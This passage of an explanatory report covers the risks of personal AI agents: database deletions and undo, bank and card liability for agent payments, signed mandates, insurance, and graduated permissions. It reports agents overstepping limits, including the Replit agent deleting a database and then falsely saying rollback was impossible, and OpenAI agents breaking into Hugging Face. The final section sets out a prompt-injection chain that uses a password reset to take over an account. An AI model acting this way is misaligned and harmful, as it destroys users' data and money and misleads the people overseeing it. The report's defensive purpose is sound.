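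By April 30, both Crane and Railway said the deleted data was back (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC). Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, according to the company's own account (Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Particle News reported that the recovered data came from these disaster backups.

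The two first-hand accounts differ in places, and both writers had a stake in the matter. Crane wrote that the routine backups were deleted with the volume, and cited a warning in Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab wrote that the command also triggered deletion of the backups, which made them look unavailable. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could access, whereas Abdelwahab said more limited tokens existed but the token creation process didn't make that choice clear. They agree that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Crane couldn't restore the recent data himself when he needed it.

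Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by direct command, which agents tend to use, took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for both. Crane had alerted the company within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so that window would almost certainly have saved him the whole weekend.

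Backups must therefore be stored where the agent cannot delete them, even with credentials it finds on the same computer. The token that could delete the data could also delete the copies stored with the volume, but not the offsite copies. For a home user, a mailbox's bin is not a backup if the agent can empty it, and a synchronised folder may copy a deletion to every device within seconds. An exported copy of the mailbox on a drive the agent never has access to is much safer, provided the user updates it more often than every three months.

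### Whether undo makes people careless

People who know they can reverse a mistake may check less, and an agent's developer may leave out a confirmation step because deleted items can be recovered from the bin. If users check the results half as often and the average delay before they notice an error grows from two days to four, the share of errors they undo within a 48-hour window falls from 63% to 39%.

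But only severe carelessness would cancel the benefit. When undo removes 63% of the harm, errors must become 2.7 times as common before the user is worse off than with no undo. With the longer delay, when undo removes 39%, the threshold is still about 1.6 times. Slower checking hardly affects a 30-day bin.

Models may also be less cautious when an action can be reversed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* repeated some of its tests on 13 agents with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one test, four of the agents apparently went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often. That could be good judgement, since an agent ought to hesitate less when a mistake would do less harm. It becomes dangerous if the agent is wrong about which actions it can reverse.

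The more serious risk is that users carry habits from reversible actions over to irreversible ones. Someone who has restored a dozen files without trouble may also stop reading outgoing emails, which file history can't recall. A developer can guard against this by keeping undo for files and calendars while still requiring confirmation before any irreversible action.

### Who decides that an action is reversible

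Often the tool's developer says whether an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers attach hints that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 59% of 2,766 tools. The standard warns against relying on hints from untrusted sources, and it has no hint for actions that the user can offset but not erase.

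Waghmare and Sufi compared developers' hints with their own registry for 481 tools, and the two implied different classes for 118 of them, about a quarter. For 33 tools, the hints made the action look easier to undo than the registry did. But the registry may itself be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 matched. Nearly all the mismatches put the action in a class that is harder to undo. These figures measure disagreement, so they don't show how often a model is wrong.

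EvoUndo's 41% is closer to an error rate, since it counts model-written recovery programs that failed, but it covers only changes to an agent's own software. For personal accounts, the evidence is still a handful of incidents and side remarks, in which agents have both underestimated and overestimated the damage they did. When Crane questioned the agent that had deleted his database, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation fits what happened, though it may not be the real cause. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. A more trusting user might have given up on the data, but Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts in the AI Incident Database.

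Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any unknown action as irreversible and by default asks the user about everything except reading and exact restoration. When they replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, the software asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule of asking before every change. Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of requests in this test, though it can help users see which ones deserve their attention.

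Users can test some cases themselves by creating a worthless file, email or calendar entry, having the agent delete it, and trying to recover it a day later. The test takes a few minutes. They can also ask the agent to empty the bin, to see whether its access token allows that.

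## If an agent loses money, can the user get it back?

Once an agent has made a payment, the user needs the shop, the bank, the card company or the agent's maker to return the money. The law and their contracts determine when they have to. In the United States, someone who gave an agent access to a bank account will probably bear the cost of its honest mistakes. Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. Lawmakers wrote all these rules with human helpers in mind, so it is still uncertain how some of them apply to AI agents.

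### What the banks found

In late October 2026, Axios reported that several large US banks had detected AI agents inside customers' accounts. Many of the customers had given an agent their username and password, which usually breaks the bank's rules. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an Axios reporter said that in other cases the agents appeared to do things the customer hadn't authorised, such as calling the bank with a complaint.

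There is little evidence that agents have acted on their own. The claim that some exceeded their instructions came only from Axios, although Reuters had its own sources for the banks' decision to block agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and its report did not establish that anyone lost money, as Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* noted. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks also can't easily tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions, because their records don't show what the customer asked for.

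One of the few figures comes from the broker Charles Schwab, whose chief executive said it was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. Financial Express reported that Muse alone had more than 10 million users by November. Schwab's number is tiny by comparison, though it includes only the attempts Schwab recognised.

### Blocking agents and shifting the risk

The banks responded by restricting access, changing their terms, or both. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Citi's terms on losses come from TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

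| Institution | Access for outside agents | Who bears the loss under its terms |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | no logins with the customer's password; read-only data through approved connections | the customer, who authorises everything the agent does (from January 1, 2027) |
| Citi | no logins or transactions; limited read-only data through approved connections | the customer, even if someone hacks the agent |
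| Wells Fargo | allowed, at the customer's risk | the customer, for every transaction the agent starts (from November 24, 2026) |
| Charles Schwab | blocked; read-only connections in development | not reported |

Citi's new terms do not apply to its own AI tools. Wells Fargo also expects customers to withdraw an agent's permission in good time, keep proof of this, and produce it on request, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna*. A spokesperson explained that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carries on anyway.

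Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, though giving an agent a bank password does carry real risks. An agent could move idle cash from a current account paying about 0.1% to one paying 3.3% or more. On $10,000, that would raise the customer's interest from about $10 a year to at least $330, at the expense of banks that rely on low-interest deposits. One estimate put the industry's potential loss at $47 billion a year.

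David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that banks should support agents that customers direct. He cited American Express, which is an authorised connection in Muse, so users can grant, limit and revoke access, The Blaze reported. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and said that full access with the user's password needed more caution. He and the banks both accept agents that read balances, but they disagree on how soon, and through what kind of connection, agents should be able to move money.

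### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

The main US law on lost bank payments is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Regulation E, which puts the Act into practice, covers debit cards, bank transfers and payment apps. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone other than the customer started it.
2. That person had no actual authority to start it.
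3. The customer received no benefit from it.

However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer in time typically loses no more than $500, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Carelessness doesn't raise that limit, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. If the exception applies, the customer can lose everything. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, which doesn't mention software, a customer who gives a family member or co-worker access is "fully liable" when that person exceeds their authority.

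Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank password and asks it to pay a $90 electricity bill, and the agent pays $900. A court could treat the agent like the co-worker, in which case the exception applies and the customer loses. It could also treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser. The customer would then have started the transfer, so the first condition wouldn't be met and the customer would still lose.

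Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes such disputes between customers and banks as largely settled in the banks' favour, but Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the Act. Goodwin's reading fits the exception better when the agent makes a mistake without being attacked. Attacks are harder to classify, as the table shows.

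| What happened | Likely result under the Act | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the bank password from the agent's maker and sends money | the bank refunds most or all of it | fairly certain, because official guidance covers a similar hack |
| The agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person | the customer bears the loss | probable, by analogy with human helpers |
| A prompt injection makes the agent pay an attacker | unclear | open |
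| The agent pays after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | the bank refunds most or all of it | probable, by the same analogy |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (first row) classes a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker makes it with account details stolen from a company the customer shared them with. A prompt injection is different because the attacker never holds the password. The customer could argue that the attacker started the transfer by fraud, and the bank could reply that the customer had given access to the agent that made it.

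According to the same guidance, no contract can waive a customer's rights under the Act, so Citi's clause on hacked agents cannot remove a refund that the Act guarantees. Banks' new terms are likely to matter most where the Act is unclear, because a bank can cite them as evidence that the customer authorised the agent.

The exception also makes it important to tell the bank when an agent loses its permission, because disconnecting the agent in its own app does not notify the bank. After the bank sends the statement showing a wrong payment, the customer has 60 days to report the error, and the bank must then investigate promptly.

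### What remains unsettled

As of November 2026, Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes, had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on agents, but he also warned companies against using agents to escape blame. Hill (2026) reported in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial services lawyers expected the question to reach the courts.

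If the bank owes nothing, the user can still sue the company that runs the agent. The attorney Douglas Wood was therefore too pessimistic when he told CBS News that the user's only remedy is to cut the bot off because nobody can sue it. Goodwin considers disputes between users and these platforms the less settled and riskier area. The user would have to get past any limits on liability in the platform's terms and show that the agent, not the user's own instruction, caused the error. A complete audit log would be valuable evidence of the cause, but the company may be the only one that has it.

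European rules don't clearly entitle the user to a refund. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that Britain's reimbursement scheme for scam victims and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, both assume that a human decides to pay. If an agent pays the wrong bill by mistake, nobody has been scammed. A prompt injection is closer to a scam, but the attacker manipulates the software rather than deceiving the customer.

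### Credit cards and returned goods

Credit card purchases fall under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act. The Act typically limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the cardholder's conduct made the buyer look authorised. An agent with the user's card probably has this authority, even if it overspends.

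Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This gives them more room to back out of an agent's purchase, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Mondaq's reprint of the Goodwin briefing. If the user asked for black shoes but the agent ordered brown ones, a shop that sends brown shoes has delivered what the agent agreed to buy. The user has a much stronger case if the agent ordered the right shoes and the shop sent the wrong ones.

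Fortune (2026) reported that Visa intends to handle agent purchases with essentially its usual two questions: whether the consumer really intended to buy, and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. Visa's Jack Forestell acknowledged a gap where both answers are yes but "something happened in the middle". The brown shoes are one such case, and Visa is changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to address these cases.

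The user might also try to cancel the contract with the shop. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10 allows an individual to cancel after making an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", such as an automated checkout. This applies only if the checkout gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

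A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site without a review page could use this rule. The rule is harder to apply if the shopper's agent types 11, because section 10 covers errors made by the individual. The shopper could reply that the agent's actions are legally their own, so its errors should be too. But most shops have a review page, and a shop could argue that showing it to the agent was enough.

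### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It gives the user a chance to correct the agent before paying. A purchase works like this:

1. The user adds a credit card once.
2. The user's dot chooses the items and shows the user the merchant, the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, and OpenAI's system records what the user authorised.
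4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The merchant charges the token, and the charge appears on the real card.
6. The merchant confirms the order. Until then, the user can't assume that the purchase went through, as CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) pointed out.

The token hides the real card number from both the agent and the merchant, so neither can leak it, but it doesn't make the agent better at choosing purchases. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reported that merchants' fraud systems may also flag a legitimate agent and decline or cancel its order.

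The record can help either side in a dispute. If the user approved $60 and the merchant charged $80, it supports the user. If the agent chose the wrong printer cartridge and the user approved it without noticing, the record shows that the user agreed to buy that cartridge. The card's protections still cover eligible disputes, such as claims over defective items, but a working cartridge for a different printer isn't defective. The remaining option is to return it, which depends on the merchant's policy. The merchant stays in charge of returns, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

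Myle observed in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* that the launch materials did not fully explain how refunds or agent errors would work. That will matter more if OpenAI carries out its plan to let users approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category or time. An agent could then buy the wrong cartridge without the user seeing it first.

### What a signed mandate proves

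Once agents buy things unattended, merchants and banks will want proof of the user's instructions that they can check for themselves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides this proof through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. The user's device signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If someone later changes the amount in the mandate from $60 to $80, the check fails.

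In Google's original design, the type of mandate depends on whether the user is present. If they are, the merchant signs the basket's contents and price, and the user then signs the same basket. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, such as "running shoes, size 8, under $120, by Friday", and the agent shops within those limits.

A valid signature shows that someone used the key on the user's device to approve those exact terms, but not that the user read them carefully or that the purchase was wise. An agent that pays $119 for shoes sold elsewhere for $70 has stayed within the intent mandate. If it pays $150, anyone who compares the charge with the mandate can see that it exceeded its authority. A detailed mandate therefore protects the user better than a vague one, but it takes longer to write, which reduces the time the agent saves.

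Proof that the agent exceeded its authority doesn't guarantee a refund. If a court treats the agent like a co-worker who was lent a debit card, the user is liable even for the $150. The mandate helps most if the merchant or card network rejects payments outside its limits, or if the network's own rules promise a refund, which they can do even when the law doesn't require one. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* reports that an industry coalition and Meta have proposed using intent mandates and tokens to define an agent's authority. Meta sells an agent, so it has a stake in how liability is split between the user and the company.

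### Insurance, guarantees and certificates

Insurance shifts the cost of an agent's errors to an insurer but doesn't prevent them. In an invented example, an agent makes four payments a month, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and loses an average of $500 on each error. The expected loss is $2 a month. If an insurer covers all such losses for $3 a month, the user pays a small regular amount instead of occasionally losing about $500.

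The price of insurance can still be evidence that an agent is reliable. An insurer that charges $3 presumably expects to pay out less than that. If each error costs $500, the insurer must believe that the agent gets fewer than 3 in 2,000 payments wrong, or 0.15%. It can estimate that rate by pooling the claims of thousands of customers, and it loses money if the estimate is too low.

That inference works only if the policy covers most of the losses. An insurer can also keep the price low by excluding prompt injection, capping payouts or making claims difficult. When a product is new, the insurer has few past claims, so the price may be little more than a guess. A user would learn most from how many claims were made, how many were paid and why others were refused.

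A refund guarantee from the agent's maker is informative for a similar reason, because it costs a careless company more than a careful one. At $50 per error, a company whose agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong would pay $50,000 per million payments, and one with a 1% error rate would pay $500,000. The guarantee also gives the company a financial reason to reduce errors, which it largely lacks when users bear the losses. But a rich company might accept the higher cost for a while to attract customers, so a guarantee is only moderate evidence that an agent makes few errors.

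Certification can add direct evidence if it involves testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has a standard for agents, AIUC-1, which includes security, safety and reliability, and businesses that meet it can apply for insurance against their agents' failures. The policyholder is the business, so a user who loses money benefits only if the business owes them compensation. A certificate also has the same weaknesses as the tests behind it, so a user needs to know what the auditors tested and whether the business has changed the model since.

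Users can also limit their losses without relying on a promise of repayment. The investment app Robinhood makes customers bear the risk of its agent accounts, but it keeps the money in them separate, sets limits and includes a switch to stop the agent, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. If the separation holds and the account can't borrow, a customer who deposits $200 can lose at most $200.

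## How should permissions widen as evidence accumulates?

A customer who gives an agent a separate account with $200 in it has limited the loss before learning anything about the agent. If the agent works well for months, the customer will want it to do more and has to decide how much more. Under graduated permissions, the agent's access starts narrow and widens in steps as evidence accumulates.

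### What the agent can do and who decides

An agent's access can widen through more powerful tools or through less supervision of the tools it already has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call the first agency and the second autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

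| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | collaborator | shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | consultant | gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | approver | steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | observer | watches, and can only switch the agent off |

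A program that runs calculations all night without supervision has high autonomy but little agency. An agent that can use a browser, a mailbox and a payment card but must ask before every step has the opposite combination. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy whatever the model's capability, so a better model is not in itself a reason to stop asking the user for approval.

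*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts these levels for regulated industries, points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and the cost of reversal, not on who approved it. A bank transfer is no easier to recall because the user approved it. It therefore makes sense to order permissions by the harm each action can do, and to decide separately how closely to supervise it.

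### A ladder for one assistant

Suppose a freelance writer connects an assistant to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card. The table shows one possible way to widen the assistant's permissions in steps. The numbers are suggestions, and nobody has tested this sequence.

| Step | What could go wrong | Technical limit | Evidence for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | the assistant leaks private mail or misreports it | read-only token for chosen folders; no open web browsing; expiry after 30 days | 50 correct answers to questions the writer can check |
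| Draft | a draft contains a wrong fee or an invented promise, and the writer sends it unread | no permission to send or pay | 100 drafts in a row without a significant error |
| Take reversible actions | the assistant repeats one mistake across hundreds of items | at most 20 changes an hour; no permission to empty the bin | 300 correct changes and a successful test of undo |
| Take irreversible actions within limits | a file goes to the wrong client, or money goes to a thief | allowed recipients; spending caps at the card issuer; expiry after 90 days | a record that covers the largest loss the account allows |
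| Act freely | anything the credentials permit | only the money and data within reach | none, as this is the last step |

Even when the assistant can only read, a hostile email can redirect it. If it can also open any web page, it might put private text into the address of a page the attacker controls. The ban on open browsing prevents this. The writer can collect evidence by asking the assistant questions with known answers, such as which of last year's invoices are still unpaid.

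Drafts provide evidence with little extra work, since the user has to read each one before sending it anyway. If 100 drafts contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. If a provider doesn't offer a permission that allows drafting but not sending, the assistant can write its drafts in a separate document.

For reversible actions, the writer needs evidence that the undo works as well as evidence about the assistant. The writer can test the undo by deleting and restoring a message. The limit of 20 changes an hour keeps a misunderstood instruction from affecting the whole mailbox before anyone checks.

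A list of allowed recipients protects the writer as soon as the assistant can send email. An assistant that can email only 30 known clients cannot send a contract to a stranger, though it can still send one client's contract to another. Payments need a cap as well as a list, because the assistant can still send the wrong amount to an approved payee.

Few people could collect enough evidence to let an agent act freely in their main mailbox or bank account. Feng and colleagues see a case for fully autonomous agents where the agent works in a closed environment that protects the outside world, or where users' interventions make the results worse. The writer's nearest equivalent to a closed environment is a spare mailbox and a card holding no more than the writer can afford to lose. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approvals with an automatic reviewer, but according to Anthropic's *Auto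 mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

An assistant can be on different steps for different tasks. The writer might let it file newsletters on its own but only draft letters to the landlord.

### Permissions that expire

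*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that could carry such limits from one service to another. The design extends OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in, and uses three tokens:

1. The user's ID token, from the service where the user signs in, identifies the user.
2. The agent's ID token identifies the agent and describes it.
3. The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for that user. It lists the agent's permissions and includes conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

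A service checks that the delegation token matches valid tokens for the user and the agent before it grants access. The writer's delegation token might allow the assistant to email 30 listed addresses until March 31. Because the agent presents its own identity, a bank could tell it apart from the customer, which banks struggled to do in October 2026.

An expiry date on an agent's token also means that the agent loses access unless the user decides to renew it, and renewal is a natural occasion to look at the agent's record. With a permanent token, the agent keeps its access for years after the user has forgotten about it.

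Today's login standards make it difficult to widen an agent's permissions gradually. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, assumes that a person is present to consent and that access passes from one program to one service. But agents may act hours after the person consents and hand parts of a job to other agents. Developers who use OAuth unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a key that grants too much access.

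A better rule is that when one agent hands a task to another, the permissions may narrow but never widen. If the writer's assistant can spend $50, an agent it uses to book a train should be able to spend $50 at most. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that lets a service verify the whole chain of handovers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a prototype that uses cryptography to stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. But a language model may still choose the original permissions, and cryptography cannot correct a bad choice. If a product can't make permissions expire, users can get some of the benefit by setting a calendar reminder to disconnect the agent.

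### How large a payment to allow

A promotion rule turns the length of a clean record into a spending cap. Let m be the number of payments a month, n the number of past payments without an error, C the cap on each payment and B the average monthly loss the user can tolerate. The user allows the cap only if:

m × (3/n) × C ≤ B

The term 3/n is the upper bound on the error rate from the rule of three. The formula assumes that an error loses the whole payment. Solving for the cap gives:

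C ≤ (B × n) / (3 × m)

Suppose the assistant makes 10 payments a month, has made 300 without an error, and the writer can tolerate an average loss of $5 a month. The error rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%, so the assistant should average at most 0.1 wrong payments a month. At $50 each, these would cost $5 a month, so C, the limit on each payment, is $50.

If the assistant can make only ten payments a month, the $50 cap on each payment also limits the worst monthly loss to $500, even if an attacker takes over the assistant and every payment is wrong. But a hijacked assistant could make a hundred payments of $50 if nothing enforced the limit of ten, so the writer also needs the card issuer to enforce a monthly ceiling of $500.

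The table keeps m at 10 and B at $5.

| Record | Cap per payment | Worst month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 clean payments | $5 | $50 |
| 300 clean payments | $50 | $500 |
| 300 payments with one error | $32 | $320 |
| 300 clean payments under an older model, which the writer counts as 60 | $10 | $100 |
| 3,000 clean payments | $500 | $5,000 |

Under this rule, each clean month raises the cap by only a third of B, or $1.67, so the assistant needs two and a half years to reach $50, no matter how many payments it makes. To raise the cap faster, the writer can accept a larger loss or collect evidence before the assistant can pay anything. If the writer has several years of old bills, the assistant can prepare a payment for each, and the writer can compare the amounts and payees with the bank statements. This could supply most of the evidence about misread amounts in a weekend, but it doesn't test whether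 a payment would go through, and old bills probably include few fraudulent ones.

The cap is conservative because the formula assumes that none of the money is recovered. But it is too high if the writer overlooks errors. If the writer notices only half of them, 300 apparently clean payments count as 150, and the cap falls to $25.

A cap works only if something other than the agent enforces it. India's central bank has proposed rules that would give bank customers most of the limits this step needs, although the rules were designed to prevent fraud, not to control AI agents. Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* reports that customers could set a maximum for each payment, for each payee per day and for all digital payments per day, and could switch off payment channels at certain hours. A "stop switch" would block outgoing payments that the customer initiates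 but would not cancel existing standing instructions, so payments would continue for a subscription that an agent had already set up. If the central bank adopts the rules, they will take effect by July 1, 2027.

### When to take permissions back

After a model update, less of an agent's past record should count, as in the table. Feng and colleagues apply the same idea in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, though renewal would be quicker after a minor update. To set the level, testers would first run the agent without a user's help, then add help in stages until it reached a required success rate. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this test would show how much supervision an agent needs.

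The assistant should also go back to drafting whenever it takes on a new kind of task. If it has paid only electricity and phone bills, its record is weak evidence of how well it would book flights, which requires choosing between dates, fares and refund terms.

How far to demote an agent after an incident depends on the type of failure. After an isolated mistake, such as two swapped digits, the writer can recalculate the cap, which falls from $50 to $32. After overreach, a successful prompt injection or a false report, the agent should return to read-only access until someone finds the cause. The same cause could produce another failure the next day, so statistics that assume independent errors no longer apply. A false report also casts doubt on the agent's clean record, since earlier errors may have gone unnoticed.

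The writer should revoke the token with the provider first, then save the log, and only then ask the assistant for an explanation. Revoking access may not remove information the agent has already saved. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, an OpenAI dot keeps the information it saved from an app after its owner disconnects the app. To clear that information, the owner has to reset the whole dot, which also deletes its scheduled tasks.

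Software can also reduce an agent's permissions automatically. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after repeated refusals. Similarly, a personal agent could lose its permission to pay after three refused payments, which would help most when its owner is asleep.

OpenAI applies a similar ladder to its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: a model first works in an isolated research environment, then does practical work for employees, and finally reaches customers. The model needs a safety review before it can advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In response, OpenAI restructured its research systems to cut them off from the internet and tightened the first stage for later models.

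### What people do as they gain experience

The best data on how users widen permissions come from a February 2026 Anthropic study. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that it covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, which connects other companies' software to its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the rate at 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users.

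Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust. On this reading, people who have seen the agent handle ordinary commands stop approving each one and instead step in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped watching would have no reason to interrupt more. The study's estimate that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible also makes the relaxed approach look more sensible.

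Habit could also explain the figures. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but someone on auto-approval has to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if total supervision fell. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and jc-aiwiki notes that the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. But if users were weighing the evidence, they might also have become more cautious for a while after each release, because their experience was with the old model.

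Anthropic published stronger evidence that people approve permission prompts out of habit in August 2026, when it argued for making auto mode the default. Its users were approving 97% of prompts. It then ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fifty harmless prompts are some evidence that the next will be harmless, but by the rule of three they are consistent with a danger rate of up to 6%, and the testers could have recognized the danger just by reading the command.

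The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic had a product to promote. In the company's own data, people also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not approve everything by reflex. They seem to judge a whole plan more carefully than one small command in a long series, which is a reason to ask them to approve the plan instead of each step, provided the later steps stay within it.

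Some users also give the agent more freedom than they may realise. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python code, for example, which in practice allows almost any action.

The February study does not show which explanation matters more. Its auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged more than four a day. These heavy users may have been more comfortable with risk from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have quit before logging many sessions. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the setting to match a preference they already had. The 0.8% figure comes from one company's customers,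 many of them programmers, whose tools make changes unusually easy to reverse. The share could be much higher for a personal agent that sends email all day.

After a serious incident, a user who relies on evidence would return to manual approval, while a user acting from habit would carry on. The published averages don't show what people did after such incidents. Before widening permissions, a user can guard against habit by writing down the conditions for widening them again and for going back.

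### The controls that dots offer

OpenAI's dots already use parts of such a ladder. Search Engine Journal reports that their background mode is read-only apart from private notes, and that neither the dot nor its owner's settings can override this restriction. According to Engadget, dots doing other work start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and owners can add Custom Rules that specify which actions need approval.

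Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends letting the dot draft emails but not send them, and telling it that approval of one message doesn't cover the next. It also suggests telling the dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. Without that rule, the dot could take "find a coffee maker for under $100" as permission to buy one.

The steps between asking every time and acting freely are less developed. Tyagi reported in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* that the wallet launched without the planned spending limits that users could approve in advance. The wallet's approval check also doesn't cover every way to pay, since a dot can make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shops' websites. A spending limit on the wallet alone wouldn't apply to those cards.

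Access to files is coarser still. At a conference in October 2026, Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, conceded that the company still had to build "super granular" controls, according to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which relayed a report by TechCrunch. TechCrunch found that dots did not accept read-only access to cloud drives, so anyone who wanted a dot to read their files had to let it change them too. Dropbox offers separate permissions for reading and writing, so Dropbox, at least, doesn't seem to be what prevents read-only access.

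Embiricos also said that users had criticised the cautious initial settings, which made dots constantly ask for permission, and that OpenAI would adjust them. Finer controls would address both complaints, because a user who can allow access to one folder or one recipient doesn't have to choose between constant questions and broad access. OpenAI's workplace agents come closer to this. By default, they ask before every change to a connected app, and some apps let the user choose which changes need approval, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

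A dot can also start with more permissions than its owner intended, because it shares app permissions with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If a user gave ChatGPT permission to edit files months ago, a new dot has that permission too. The owner should review existing connections before giving the dot its first task.

### Permissions that combine

A ladder that grants permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. Suppose the writer's assistant has read-only access to the mailbox and, for a separate job, a web browser. A hidden instruction in an email could then lead it through these steps:

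1. It opens a shop's website and asks to reset the writer's password.
2. The shop emails a reset link to the writer.
3. The assistant reads the email and opens the link.
4. It sets a new password and has control of the shop account, including any card saved there.

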